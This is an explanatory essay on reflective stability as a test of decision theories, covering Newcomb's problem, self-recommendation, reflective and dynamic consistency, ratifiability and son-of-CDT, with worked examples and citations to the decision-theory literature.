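# Reflective stability as a test of decision theories

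## What would it mean for a decision theory to reject itself?

A decision theory is an account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Philosophers and economists mostly compare rival theories by describing a puzzle and checking which theory gives the verdict that looks right. Reflective stability is a different test, which applies a theory to the choice of a theory. Suppose an agent follows some theory and can pick any rule for making its later choices. The theory rejects itself if, by its own standards, the agent should replace the rule it already has. Some of the best-known theories do this in at least some situations, and decision theorists disagree about whether it counts against them.

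In one example, an agent will face two boxes tomorrow. One is transparent and holds \$1,000. The other is opaque and holds either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Tonight, a predictor that is right 99% of the time will examine the agent and put the \$1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects the agent to take only that box. This afternoon, before the examination, the agent can rewrite the rule it uses to make decisions.

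Suppose the agent currently follows causal decision theory (CDT), on which one should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. If it still follows CDT tomorrow, it will take both boxes, because nothing it does then can change what is in the opaque one. The predictor will foresee this and leave the opaque box empty. But changing the rule this afternoon would very probably cause the predictor to fill it. So CDT recommends that the agent stop using CDT before nightfall. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of advanced AI, used this pattern to argue against CDT in a 2010 manuscript.

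### Expected utility, computed two ways

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Pettigrew (2023) gives an example in *On choosing how to choose*. A patient has one of two illnesses and is 40% confident that it is the first. Medicine 1 leads to a utility of 9 if the patient has the first illness and 3 if the second. Medicine 2 leads to utilities of 0 and 10, respectively. The expected utility of medicine 1 is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and that of medicine 2 is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. An agent who maximizes expected utility takes medicine 2, even though it risks the worst outcome.

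In that example the choice of medicine has no bearing on which illness the patient has. Often an act does bear on the facts that settle its outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if the exam will go well, and wasted effort if it will go badly, and who therefore doesn't study. The student has forgotten that studying raises the chance of passing. To avoid the mistake, expected utility has to use the probability of each outcome *if* the agent performs the act:

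$$EU(a) = \sum_j P(o_j \text{ if } a)\; U(o_j)$$

Here $a$ is an act, the $o_j$ are its possible outcomes and $U$ gives their utilities. The "if" is a placeholder, and *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham, 2010) and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) both present the standard theories as different ways of filling it, which makes it easy to see how much those theories share. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the highest expected utility, using the probabilities of outcomes conditional on performing that act. CDT uses causal probabilities instead.

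| EDT | CDT |
|---|---|
| $\sum_j P(o_j \mid a)\; U(o_j)$ | $\sum_j P(o_j \mid do(a))\; U(o_j)$ |

The conditional probability $P(o_j \mid a)$ is the probability that the outcome and the act both occur, divided by the probability of the act. Roughly, it is how likely the agent would consider the outcome after learning that it had performed the act. The expression $do(a)$ comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. To compute $P(o_j \mid do(a))$, one sets the act to $a$ in the agent's model of what causes what, recalculates everything the act influences and leaves the rest unchanged.

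The two quantities differ when an act is evidence for something it doesn't cause. For example, if a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but the first toss has no influence on the second. Causal theorists define the causal probability in several competing ways, and some avoid it by averaging over hypotheses about what the agent cannot influence. These approaches agree whenever their background assumptions hold, and their differences don't matter for the problems below.

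An observation is whatever the agent learns before it acts, and both formulas can include one to the right of the bar. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Suppose someone will see either clouds or a clear sky, and can then take an umbrella or leave it. After looking up, they have two acts to choose between, but beforehand they have four policies. An agent that rewrites its decision rule is in effect choosing a policy, because it decides all at once what it will do after each possible observation.

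### Newcomb's problem

The two boxes come from Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. In its usual form, the agent faces the boxes after the prediction has been made, with no afternoon beforehand to rewrite itself.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | \$1,000,000 | \$0 |
| Take both boxes | \$1,001,000 | \$1,000 |

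EDT recommends taking one box. If dollars measure utility and the predictor is 99% accurate about both sorts of chooser, the conditional probabilities give:

- one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a technical exception. An agent already certain that it will take both boxes gives one-boxing a probability of zero, so probabilities conditional on one-boxing are undefined.

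CDT recommends taking both boxes. The choice cannot affect a past prediction, so the opaque box has the same probability $p$ of being full whatever the agent does. Taking one box therefore has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000p$, and taking both has an expected value of $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$. Taking both is better for every value of $p$, so the agent doesn't need to know how accurate the predictor is. Lewis (1981) gives the two-boxer's reason in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*: "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand".

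The title of that paper is the one-boxers' taunt, which asks why one-boxers have all the millions if two-boxers are so smart. Causal theorists usually answer that the problem is odd because somebody has arranged to reward irrationality. Unlike the taunt, the argument from self-rejection uses only CDT's own formula, applied at an earlier time, and doesn't compare how much money the two groups have.

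Go back to the afternoon. The agent has two acts available, keeping CDT or installing a rule that takes one box, and the predictor hasn't yet looked. Whichever rule the agent leaves in place will influence what the predictor finds tonight. Assuming that the predictor is as accurate about a rewritten agent as about any other, the causal expected utilities are:

- keep CDT: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000
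- install a one-boxing rule: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

These are the same numbers EDT produced in front of the boxes, but here every probability is causal. By its own formula, a CDT agent should be willing to pay up to \$979,000 for the rewrite. The philosopher Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. An EDT agent gains nothing from the rewrite in this case because it was going to take one box anyway, but EDT has the same kind of trouble in other cases.

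### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

A second example, from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), has no predictor. Two identical deterministic agents play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each knows that the other is identical. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. The table gives the payoff to the agent whose choice is on the left.

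| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Neither agent's act causes the other's. A CDT agent therefore assigns a fixed probability $p$ that its copy cooperates, and calculates an expected payoff of $2p$ for cooperating and $3p + (1 - p) = 2p + 1$ for defecting. Defection is better by 1 whatever $p$ is. Both agents reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1. An EDT agent treats its own act as conclusive evidence about what its copy does, which leaves only the outcomes where the two acts match. It therefore expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

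Soares and Fallenstein also think it prudent to cooperate with an opponent who makes the same choice only 90% of the time. The expected payoff, conditional on each choice, is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for defecting. With these payoffs, EDT cooperates whenever the chance of a match is above 75%.

Suppose instead that the agent can rewrite itself before it is copied. The copy will inherit whatever rule the agent has then, so the agent's choice of rule now has a causal effect on what its opponent will do. The agent gets 2 if it adopts a rule that cooperates and 1 if it keeps CDT, so CDT recommends adopting the rule that cooperates. If the agent waits until after the copying, a rewrite changes only one of the two players, and CDT again favors defection.

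This case has the same structure as Newcomb's problem, with the copy's act replacing the prediction. Causal theorists usually complain that the predictor rewards irrational behavior, but that complaint is weaker here because nobody in this version is doing so.

### The argument

Both examples are instances of one argument against CDT and any theory that behaves like it:

1. Choosing which decision rule to use is itself a decision.
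2. A general theory of rational choice applies to that decision as it does to any other.
3. When one applies them to it, some theories, CDT among them, rank a rival rule above themselves.
4. A correct theory of rational choice would not rank a rival rule above itself.
5. So those theories are not correct.

The first two premises go back at least to the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who pointed out in 1982 that choosing a decision method for a whole sequence of problems is a decision problem too, and that sufficiently general rules of rational choice can be applied to it. Meacham took up the question in 2010 and showed that CDT and EDT can each fail to recommend themselves, though neither Skyrms nor Meacham was discussing machines.

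MIRI's interest was more practical. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know whether a machine able to edit its own code would fix a bad decision procedure without help. If it would, its designers would have less to worry about. They borrowed their vocabulary from Skyrms and Meacham. More recently, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) calls a theory that recommends switching to another "in some sense inconsistent". It describes the resulting condition on rationality as rather strict, and gives CDT in Newcomb's problem as an example of a theory that fails this condition.

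The argument depends mostly on premise 4, the claim that a correct theory would not prefer a rival. Yudkowsky and Soares hold roughly this view, since they expect a correct theory to "endorse its own use". They say a theory that advises its followers to abandon it as soon as possible deserves some credit for recognizing its own flaws, but is not a strong candidate for the right account of rational choice.

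Pettigrew gives an argument that is closer to a proof. Suppose a theory is correct, meaning that it classes as permissible exactly the options that are permissible. If it classes using itself as impermissible, then using it is impermissible. But it could hardly be irrational to use a theory that always gives the right verdicts. This is a contradiction, so the theory isn't correct. Pettigrew anticipates the objection that a correct theory might be too complicated for anyone to use, and sets it aside by assuming that anyone who uses a theory succeeds in picking an option it permits.

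This has limited bearing on CDT and EDT. Pettigrew targets other theories, such as those that give special weight to risk. The version of expected utility theory that passes Pettigrew's test assumes that the agent's options are independent of the state of the world, but in Newcomb's problem the two are correlated. The test also can only count against a theory, not in its favor. A theory that permits every option would recommend itself, but that is no reason to accept it.

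Few people dispute premises 1 and 2, because an agent can clearly rewrite a rule and doing so has consequences. The main objections are to the other two premises.

One of them attacks premise 4 by separating a criterion of rightness, which states what makes a choice rational, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. A true criterion could imply that agents do better by using some method other than applying the criterion itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a reply on behalf of CDT, that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares name two causal theorists, Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who accept that the agent's verdict changes over time and consider the change rational.

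Others object that premise 4 begs the question against causal theorists, who never agreed that the rule an agent would have liked to install today has any bearing on what it is rational to do tomorrow.

Premise 4 also looks too strong. A predictor could pay a fortune to exactly those agents whose rule is to take whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Nearly any sensible theory would tell its followers to adopt that rule, and it would be absurd to conclude that all these theories are wrong. Defenders of the argument accept this and add a fairness assumption, which requires that a problem reward agents for what they do or would do and not for how they think. Yudkowsky adopts a restriction of this sort, and Demski and colleagues think that any proof of stability will need one, because an environment could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are. Whether Newcomb's problem is fair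 is also disputed.

Premise 3, that CDT and some other theories prefer a rival, is open to an objection based on binding, an act that irrevocably commits an agent to a later course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued in 2004 that some apparent failures of standard decision theory show only how useful it is to be able to bind oneself. Meacham rejects this defense, but notes that if we consider only agents who can bind themselves, CDT and EDT both recommend themselves. A related objection is that the agent may not make a decision in the afternoon at all. As Schwarz describes commitment, it turns the agent's future self into an automaton that carries out a plan. If that is right, the agent has performed one act that is useful by CDT's standards, and premise 3 misdescribes it as the choice of a rival theory.

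## How do self-recommendation, reflective consistency and dynamic consistency differ?

Whether the afternoon rewrite counts as CDT rejecting itself depends on what we take the agent to be comparing. It might be comparing decision rules, or designs for the agent that will face the boxes, or today's plan with tomorrow's choice. Each comparison corresponds to a different property. People often confuse these properties, but an agent can have one and lack another.

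### Self-recommendation

In the passage of his 1982 proposal that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the choice of a decision theory for that sequence the "world decision problem". A rule is self-recommending if applying it to this choice ranks it among the best rules to adopt. Whether a rule recommends itself can depend on the world. CDT recommends itself for a world that consists of deciding whether to carry an umbrella, but not for one in which Newcomb's predictor is about to examine the agent.

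Meacham defines this exactly. In this framework, a decision problem consists of an agent's credences (its degrees of belief), its utilities and the acts open to it. A comprehensive strategy is a function that picks one available act for every possible decision problem. It covers more than a policy does, since it also specifies what the agent would do if it had different beliefs or values. One ranks these strategies from a perspective, which is a credence function paired with a utility function.

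For any rule X, let $D_X$ be the set of strategies that a follower of X might carry out. There can be several, because X may leave ties. Let $B_X(c,u)$ be the set of strategies that X ranks highest from the perspective of an agent with credences $c$ and utilities $u$. Then X is self-recommending from that perspective if

$$D_X \subseteq B_X(c,u)$$

In words, whatever a follower of X might do is among the options that X ranks best. Two agents who would choose the same act in every decision problem have the same comprehensive strategy, even if one calculates expected utilities and the other looks up the answers in a table.

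Pettigrew's later version is a "meta decision problem" in which the options are decision theories. Each state of the world fixes which decision the agent will face and how every option in it would turn out, so the value of using a theory is the value of the option it picks. This setup cannot include a predictor, so CDT's trouble with Newcomb's problem doesn't arise.

Requiring a rule to recommend itself from every perspective would be too demanding, and Meacham excludes some perspectives, such as that of an agent who expects to lose information. Suppose an agent who maximizes expected utility knows that a coin landed heads, but will forget this before being offered a bet that costs 60 cents and pays \$1 for heads. After forgetting, the agent will think heads 50% likely and turn the bet down. From today's perspective, a strategy of always betting on heads would be better, because it is certain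 to gain 40 cents.

Something similar happens if an agent expects its values to change. Meacham imagines someone who cares only about the happiness of sentient beings but expects to end up caring only about money. By her present values, it is better to promote happiness all her life than to be an expected utility maximizer, because as a maximizer she would soon start collecting money at other people's expense.

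Meacham also excludes agents who expect to break the rule. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at the local bar but believes that she would start drinking if she went. EDT recommends staying at home, because it allows for the possibility that she would drink. Yet EDT assigns a higher expected utility to the strategy of going to the bar and not drinking, because it evaluates a strategy on the assumption that she follows it.

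These exclusions are fair because none of these people has found a better way of choosing. The bettor needs a better memory, since she would do badly with any rule that relies on her later beliefs. The woman whose values will change wants her future self to pursue different ends, whatever method it uses. The alcoholic may not do what the rule prescribes. If such cases counted, nearly every sensible rule would fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of its advice.

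Meacham therefore considers only agents who believe that they will keep the same utilities, will almost certainly follow the rule, and will update by conditionalization. An agent that conditionalizes replaces its old probabilities with those same probabilities conditional on what it has learned. This requirement concerns what the agent will believe and leaves open whether it should choose by its latest beliefs.

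The agent in the two-box example meets all of these conditions, so we can't blame CDT's failure there on forgetfulness, changed values or weakness of will. Meacham's case against CDT uses an endless series of offers and doesn't need a predictor. Each offer is worth accepting whatever the agent does about the others, but accepting infinitely many is ruinous. A follower of CDT accepts them all, even though CDT gives a higher expected utility to a strategy of stopping after the first hundred.

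### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

A kind of agent is reflectively consistent if an agent of that kind would approve at least some agent of the same kind as its replacement. It is reflectively stable if such an agent would approve only replacements of that kind.

A satisficer, which accepts any option whose expected utility reaches some threshold, is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. Suppose the threshold is 10, and a satisficer can hand over its future choices either to another satisficer, with an expected utility of 12, or to an expected utility maximizer, with an expected utility of 20. It would approve either, since both meet the threshold. It is consistent because it would accept another satisficer, but not stable because it might just as well replace itself with a maximizer. The example appears in Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Reflective stability*,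 which takes it from work on "tiling" agents, agents that build successors like themselves. A CDT agent waiting for Newcomb's predictor isn't even reflectively consistent, because if it could rewrite itself, it would approve only something that isn't a CDT agent.

Arbital defines stability relative to a trait that agents can share. For example, an imaginary agent that values only the number of paperclips in existence will ordinarily build only successors that share its goal, because a successor that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips. The agent's goal is therefore stable, and could remain so even if the agent followed CDT and was about to replace CDT with another rule. The example also shows that a stable trait need not be a good one.

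An agent can easily fail to be strictly stable. An EDT agent expecting the standard Newcomb's problem is content to keep its decision rule. But if rewriting itself has no downside, it should be equally content with a rule that takes one box for some unrelated reason. EDT is self-recommending from this agent's perspective, because self-recommendation only requires that no other rule look better. The agent is not reflectively stable with respect to its decision rule, because it would also approve a different one.

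Authors use "reflectively consistent" and "reflectively stable" loosely. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) calls a decision algorithm reflectively inconsistent whenever an agent using it wishes it had a different one, and a few lines later he calls the same algorithm "unstable". Below, both terms have the narrower meanings given above, except in discussions of Yudkowsky's usage. "The argument from reflective stability" means the general argument that a correct theory would not rank a rival above itself.

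Yudkowsky's definition compares algorithms, so it depends on how an agent thinks as well as what it does. The clearest example is the Alphabetical Box, a higher-stakes version of the case in which a predictor pays agents for choosing alphabetically. A mind-reading superintelligence will kill the agent's daughter unless the agent actually chooses its box by alphabetical order. Working out that the alphabetically first box is the best one and then taking it will not save her. An agent with access to its own code would install an exception that covers only this choice and lasts only an hour. Expected utility maximization is therefore reflectively inconsistent here in Yudkowsky's sense. By contrast, Meacham's definition does not distinguish an agent who takes the box alphabetically from one who takes it after a calculation, provided they would act alike everywhere else.

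An agent can also be reflectively consistent because of its utilities alone. Yudkowsky describes a causal decision theorist so proud of thinking clearly that no amount of money could persuade it to rewrite itself. It would keep CDT even before the prediction is made. Yudkowsky considers this agent's reflective consistency trivial, because the agent values using a particular algorithm for its own sake.

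### Dynamic consistency

An agent is dynamically consistent if its later choices match the plan that it earlier judged best. The idea comes from economics. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considers a person who plans how to spend a fixed stock of resources over time, and asks whether they will stick to the best plan if they are free to reconsider it and nothing unexpected happens. At time $\tau$ this person ranks plans by

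$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\; u[C(t),t]\; dt$$

Here $C(t)$ is consumption at time $t$ and $u$ is the utility it brings then. The function $\lambda$ weights that utility according to how far $t$ is from the present, so the weights shift as the present moves forward.

Suppose someone always gives full weight to the current day's utility, a weight of 0.5 to the next day's and 0.4 to that of the day after. They can have 10 units of utility on Tuesday or 15 on Wednesday. On Monday, the Tuesday option is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the Wednesday option 0.4 × 15 = 6, so they plan to wait. On Tuesday, the options are worth 10 and 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, so they take the 10. Strotz proves that such reversals are avoidable in general only if the weight on utility $t$ days ahead is $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, which means discounting the future at a constant rate. The relative weight of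 Tuesday and Wednesday is then the same on Monday as on Tuesday.

People who foresee a reversal can precommit, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or settle for the best plan they will actually follow. Strotz precommitted by choosing to receive his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this lost him interest.

On both days the person does whatever is best by that day's standards, so the conflict is not a fault in the decision rule. Strotz sees "nothing patently irrational" about such a conflict, as long as the person takes it into account. Pettigrew mentions the standard objection to the discounting itself, which is that it lets a trader charge the person for undoing an earlier choice. That objection is to the person's tastes, and Meacham's restriction to agents with fixed utilities keeps such cases from counting against a rule.

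Yudkowsky uses the term for agents whose tastes don't change. One example is the Allais paradox. Many people prefer \$2,400 for certain to a 33/34 chance of \$2,500, but prefer a 33% chance of \$2,500 to a 34% chance of \$2,400. The second pair of gambles is the same as the first, except that the person has only a 34% chance of getting to play. Suppose a die roll at noon gives the game a 34% chance of continuing, and a switch determines which gamble the person will get at 12:05. Before noon, someone with these preferences would pay a penny to set the switch to the \$2,500 gamble. After noon, if the game is still on, they would pay another penny to set it back. They want money just as much as before, so the fault must lie in how they evaluate gambles.

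CDT also seems to violate dynamic consistency even when the agent's tastes stay fixed. In the two-box example, the agent judges in the afternoon that it is best to commit to taking one box. The next day it takes both, unless it has bound or rewritten itself. Its desire for money hasn't changed, and it has learned nothing it didn't expect.

Yudkowsky gives the causal theorist's reply to the charge that the CDT agent's preferences reverse. Ulysses ties himself up because he expects his preferences to change, whereas the CDT agent prefers \$1,001,000 to \$1,000,000 on both days and commits itself only to influence the predictor. Its preferences only seem to reverse because deciding on one box has different effects at different times. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor treats one-boxers the same whenever they decide, so the timing makes no difference to what they get. This is unlikely to persuade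 a causal theorist, who thinks it matters whether a decision causes the million or is merely correlated with it. Yudkowsky leaves the point there and turns to reflective inconsistency, which is harder to deny. A CDT agent that expects to face the predictor would prefer to have a different algorithm, whether or not its preferences have reversed.

The causal theorist's reply doesn't work if the prediction is already in the past when the agent makes its plan. The philosopher Gallow, in *Escaping the Cycle*, presents a sequence of choices of this kind, and Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, discusses it with him. An agent picks one of three boxes, A, B or C. It can then keep its box or pay \$60 to exchange it for the next one, with A following C. A reliable predictor has left empty the box that it expects the agent to end up with. It has put \$100 in the next box and a bill for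 \$100 in the remaining one. At the outset, CDT rules out any plan to exchange, because the agent could get the same box for free by picking it first. But suppose the agent now holds a box and has credence $x$ that it will keep it:

- keep: $0x - 100(1-x) = 100x - 100$
- exchange: $100x + 0(1-x) - 60 = 100x - 60$

Exchanging is better by \$40 for every value of $x$, so the agent pays. Gallow argues that causal theorists can escape this result with a better account of when a later choice counts as part of an earlier, larger one. Schwarz thinks the right choice at the second stage depends on whether the predictor can foresee how the agent will resolve its initial indecision. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind recent charges of dynamic inconsistency against CDT and EDT would support the same charge against every decision theory that satisfies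 a certain pair of attractive postulates.

Yudkowsky holds that all dynamically inconsistent agents are reflectively inconsistent in the broad sense, since they wish their future algorithm would make a different choice. The converse is false, since the parent who faces the Alphabetical Box wants a new algorithm but doesn't expect to abandon any plan.

The relation to self-recommendation depends on which decisions the agent expects to face. Pettigrew discusses Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. Suppose an agent who follows Maximin can have either 1 unit of utility for certain or a gamble that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. The agent takes the certain unit, and does so again when offered a gamble that pays 3 only if it stays dry. Taking these decisions one at a time, the agent ends up with 2 units, although the two gambles together would have paid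 3 in any weather.

Maximin still recommends itself to an agent who has no idea what decision is coming. The decision might be one in which every option is worth nothing, so all rules have the same worst case. But if the agent knows it will face exactly these two offers, Maximin ranks a rule that gambles both times above itself.

### Ratifiability and instability within one choice

Advice can also be unstable when there is no plan to keep and no rule to replace. The standard example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death is coming for him tomorrow. Death will go to the city named in an appointment book, which is based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo, and the man survives only if the book names the city he isn't in.

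Suppose the prediction is 90% accurate for either city. If the man is about to ride to Aleppo, he should be 90% confident that Death will be there, so his chance of survival is 10% if he goes and 90% if he stays. If he is about to stay, these chances are reversed. So whichever city he settles on, CDT favors the other.

Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (2019) follows the man's deliberation over time. As he leans toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death will be there, and CDT starts to recommend the other city. Under plausible assumptions, his beliefs eventually settle at 50% for each city, where neither option looks better and he has to break the tie. Armendt doesn't consider this a problem for CDT, because a theory's advice ought to change when the agent's beliefs do.

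What the man lacks is a ratifiable option, a concept due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. An act is ratifiable if it is best on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines this precisely. Let the $K_j$ be the possible states of the world that the agent can't influence. An act $A$ is ratifiable if, for every available act $B$,

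$$\sum_j P(K_j \mid A)\; u(A, K_j) \;\geq\; \sum_j P(K_j \mid A)\; u(B, K_j)$$

Both sides use the probabilities that the agent would have if it had chosen $A$. Let $A$ be riding to Aleppo and $B$ be staying. If survival is worth 1 and death is worth 0, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.9, so riding isn't ratifiable. Staying isn't ratifiable either. Meacham calls a decision unstable when no act is ratifiable. Tossing a coin would be ratifiable if Death couldn't predict the result, but it would also raise the man's chance of survival to 50%, and Meacham regards that as a different decision problem.

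In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. An agent who supposes that it will take one box expects the opaque box to be full, but would still get \$1,000 more by taking both. So CDT's advice in front of the boxes is stable, even though CDT prefers a different rule beforehand. In Damascus, CDT's advice is unstable, but the man has no reason to want a different rule, even before Death's book is complete, because any rule that sends him to a definite city leaves him with the same 10% chance of surviving.

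Instability can become a problem over time if the agent decides in small steps. In a variant by Reed Richter that Meacham discusses, the man is halfway between the cities, an hour from each. Night falls in five hours, and jackals will eat him if he is still on the road then. A follower of CDT walks toward one city until he thinks Death is probably there, then turns around, and keeps doing this until he barely has time to reach the nearer city. He can foresee the four wasted hours and would rather have walked straight to either city.

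Insisting on ratifiable plans does not guarantee dynamic consistency either. Schwarz considers a strict version of CDT that permits only the best of the ratifiable options. An agent can press or not press each of two buttons in turn, and an infallible predictor has already set the payoffs:

| | Predictor expected only the first press | Predictor expected anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Press both | \$12 | \$10 |
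| Press only the first | \$12 | \$0 |
| Press only the second | \$12 | \$0 |
| Press neither | \$15 | \$0 |

At the start, pressing both buttons is the only ratifiable plan. Pressing only the first isn't ratifiable, because an agent that supposes it will do this expects \$3 more from pressing neither. Once the agent has pressed the first button, pressing neither is no longer possible, so stopping becomes ratifiable. Stopping comes with \$12, compared with \$10 for pressing the second button, so the strict version of CDT now forbids the second press that it required at the start. A more permissive version, which allows any ratifiable option, would let the agent finish its plan.

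The last row of the following table concerns acts, and the others concern rules or agents.

| Property | What is compared with what | Has it | Lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recommending | What a rule's followers would do, with the strategies the rule ranks best from a given perspective | EDT before the usual Newcomb's problem | CDT before the prediction in Newcomb's problem |
| Reflectively consistent | An agent's own kind, with at least one replacement it would approve | A satisficer | A CDT agent free to rewrite itself before the prediction |
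| Reflectively stable | An agent's own kind, with every replacement it would approve | A paperclip maximizer, with respect to its goal | A satisficer |
| Dynamically consistent | An agent's later choices, with the plan it earlier judged best | A consumer who discounts the future at a constant rate | A consumer who gives extra weight to the present |
| Ratifiable | An act, with its alternatives, supposing that the agent chooses that act | Taking both boxes | Riding to Aleppo |

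## What would a causal decision theorist turn itself into?

A CDT agent waiting for Newcomb's predictor would approve only a replacement that follows a rule other than CDT. There are many such rules, and the agent would prefer some to others. To find the one it would most prefer, suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy examines the agent at noon and fills the boxes immediately, and the agent chooses in the evening.

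At 11 a.m., becoming a one-boxer is worth \$990,000 and staying a two-boxer is worth \$11,000, so the agent would pay up to \$979,000 to change. By 1 p.m. the boxes are closed. The only difference from 11 a.m. is that the agent's choice of rule can no longer influence the prediction, so it reasons about rewriting itself just as CDT reasons in front of the boxes. Changing now would only cost it \$1,000, and it would pay up to that much to stop somebody else from changing it.

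In a variant of this case, a second, equally accurate predictor examined the agent at 10 a.m. and set up a separate pair of boxes. At 11 a.m. the agent can install any of four rules for choosing from both pairs that evening. Its credence that the earlier predictor filled the opaque box is $q$.

| Rule installed at 11 a.m. | Causal expected value |
|---|---|
| One box from each pair | $1{,}000{,}000q + 990{,}000$ |
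| Both boxes from the 10 a.m. pair, one from the noon pair | $1{,}000{,}000q + 991{,}000$ |
| One box from the 10 a.m. pair, both from the noon pair | $1{,}000{,}000q + 11{,}000$ |
| Both boxes from each pair | $1{,}000{,}000q + 12{,}000$ |

The second rule ranks highest whatever $q$ is. By CDT's reckoning, turning into a plain one-boxer would mean giving up \$1,000 from the early pair for nothing. The 10 a.m. predictor has very probably foreseen all of this, including the rewrite, and left its opaque box empty. The agent can work that out too, but this doesn't change the ranking.

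### Two chances to change

Soares and Fallenstein get the same pattern from the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, by giving the agent two chances to rewrite itself:

1. The agent can rewrite itself.
2. Somebody copies it.
3. The original and the copy can each rewrite themselves.
4. They play one round against each other.

The payoffs are the same as before. At step 1 CDT recommends installing a rule that cooperates, because the copy will inherit it. If the agent misses that chance, a rewrite at step 3 would affect only one of the players, so according to CDT, a player that becomes a cooperator lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. Both players reason this way, leave themselves as they are and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein object that this reasoning ignores the logical fact that if one player rewrites itself, so will the other.

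Step 3 also means that the replacement an agent installs at step 1 is useful only if it governs later rewrites as well as the agent's move in the game. If CDT still governed later rewrites, both players would use step 3 to turn themselves back into defectors.

### Optimization targets and son-of-CDT

The advice changes between step 1 and step 3, even though the agent wants the same thing throughout, because preferences alone don't determine which act is best. The agent also needs a method for working out what would happen if it performed each act. Soares and Fallenstein call the preferences and this method together an optimization target. At step 1, a CDT agent traces the effects of its choice forward from step 1, and these include what the copy will be like. At step 3, it traces effects forward from step 3, and these no longer include what the copy is like. Its optimization target has therefore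 changed, although its preferences are the same. Strotz's consumer also abandons a plan as time passes, but because the weights on future utility change, whereas the CDT agent changes only the starting point of its causal calculation.

From the standpoint of step 1, the later agent will be aiming at the wrong thing. CDT therefore recommends preventing the drift, by fixing the target where it is now. At time $t$ the agent should pick the policy

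$$\pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_j P_t\big(o_j \mid do(\text{adopt } \pi)\big)\; U(o_j)$$

and follow it from then on. The expression "arg max" stands for whichever policy $\pi$ makes the sum largest. The subscript on $P_t$ is the important part, because the probabilities and the causal model both stay as they were at $t$. New observations matter only as inputs to the policy. Decision theorists call the result son-of-CDT. In Arbital's *Son of CDT*, it is the agent that a CDT agent would write if it could write the code for a successor and expected the successor to face Newcomb's problem.

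Roughly, son-of-CDT cooperates with copies made after the change and takes one box when a predictor examines it after the change. It ignores its resemblance to earlier copies and responds to predictions made before the change as CDT would. Soares and Fallenstein expect it to do well in every Newcomblike problem that begins after the change and badly in every one that began before it.

A prediction counts as coming "after" the change only if the change can influence it. If an agent rewrites itself between a 10 a.m. scan and a 3 p.m. prediction based on that scan, the prediction counts as coming before the change. Also, a resemblance that develops after the change isn't always enough for cooperation. Suppose two agents come to think alike over the following year because they attend the same lectures. If the first agent's rewrite doesn't influence what the second does, adopting a rule of cooperating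 with the second has no causal benefit, and son-of-CDT will defect.

The rule also doesn't treat every correlation as an influence. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer, while smoking is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two binding commitments, one to take a single box, which takes effect before the prediction, and one never to smoke, which takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first and refuse the second, because giving up smoking doesn't affect the lesion. Son-of-CDT therefore takes one box from the noon predictor and continues to smoke.

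### Retro Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein argue that poor scores in older problems are more than a minor flaw. Changing early doesn't ensure that an agent will face few of these problems, because anyone who has its original code can create one at any time.

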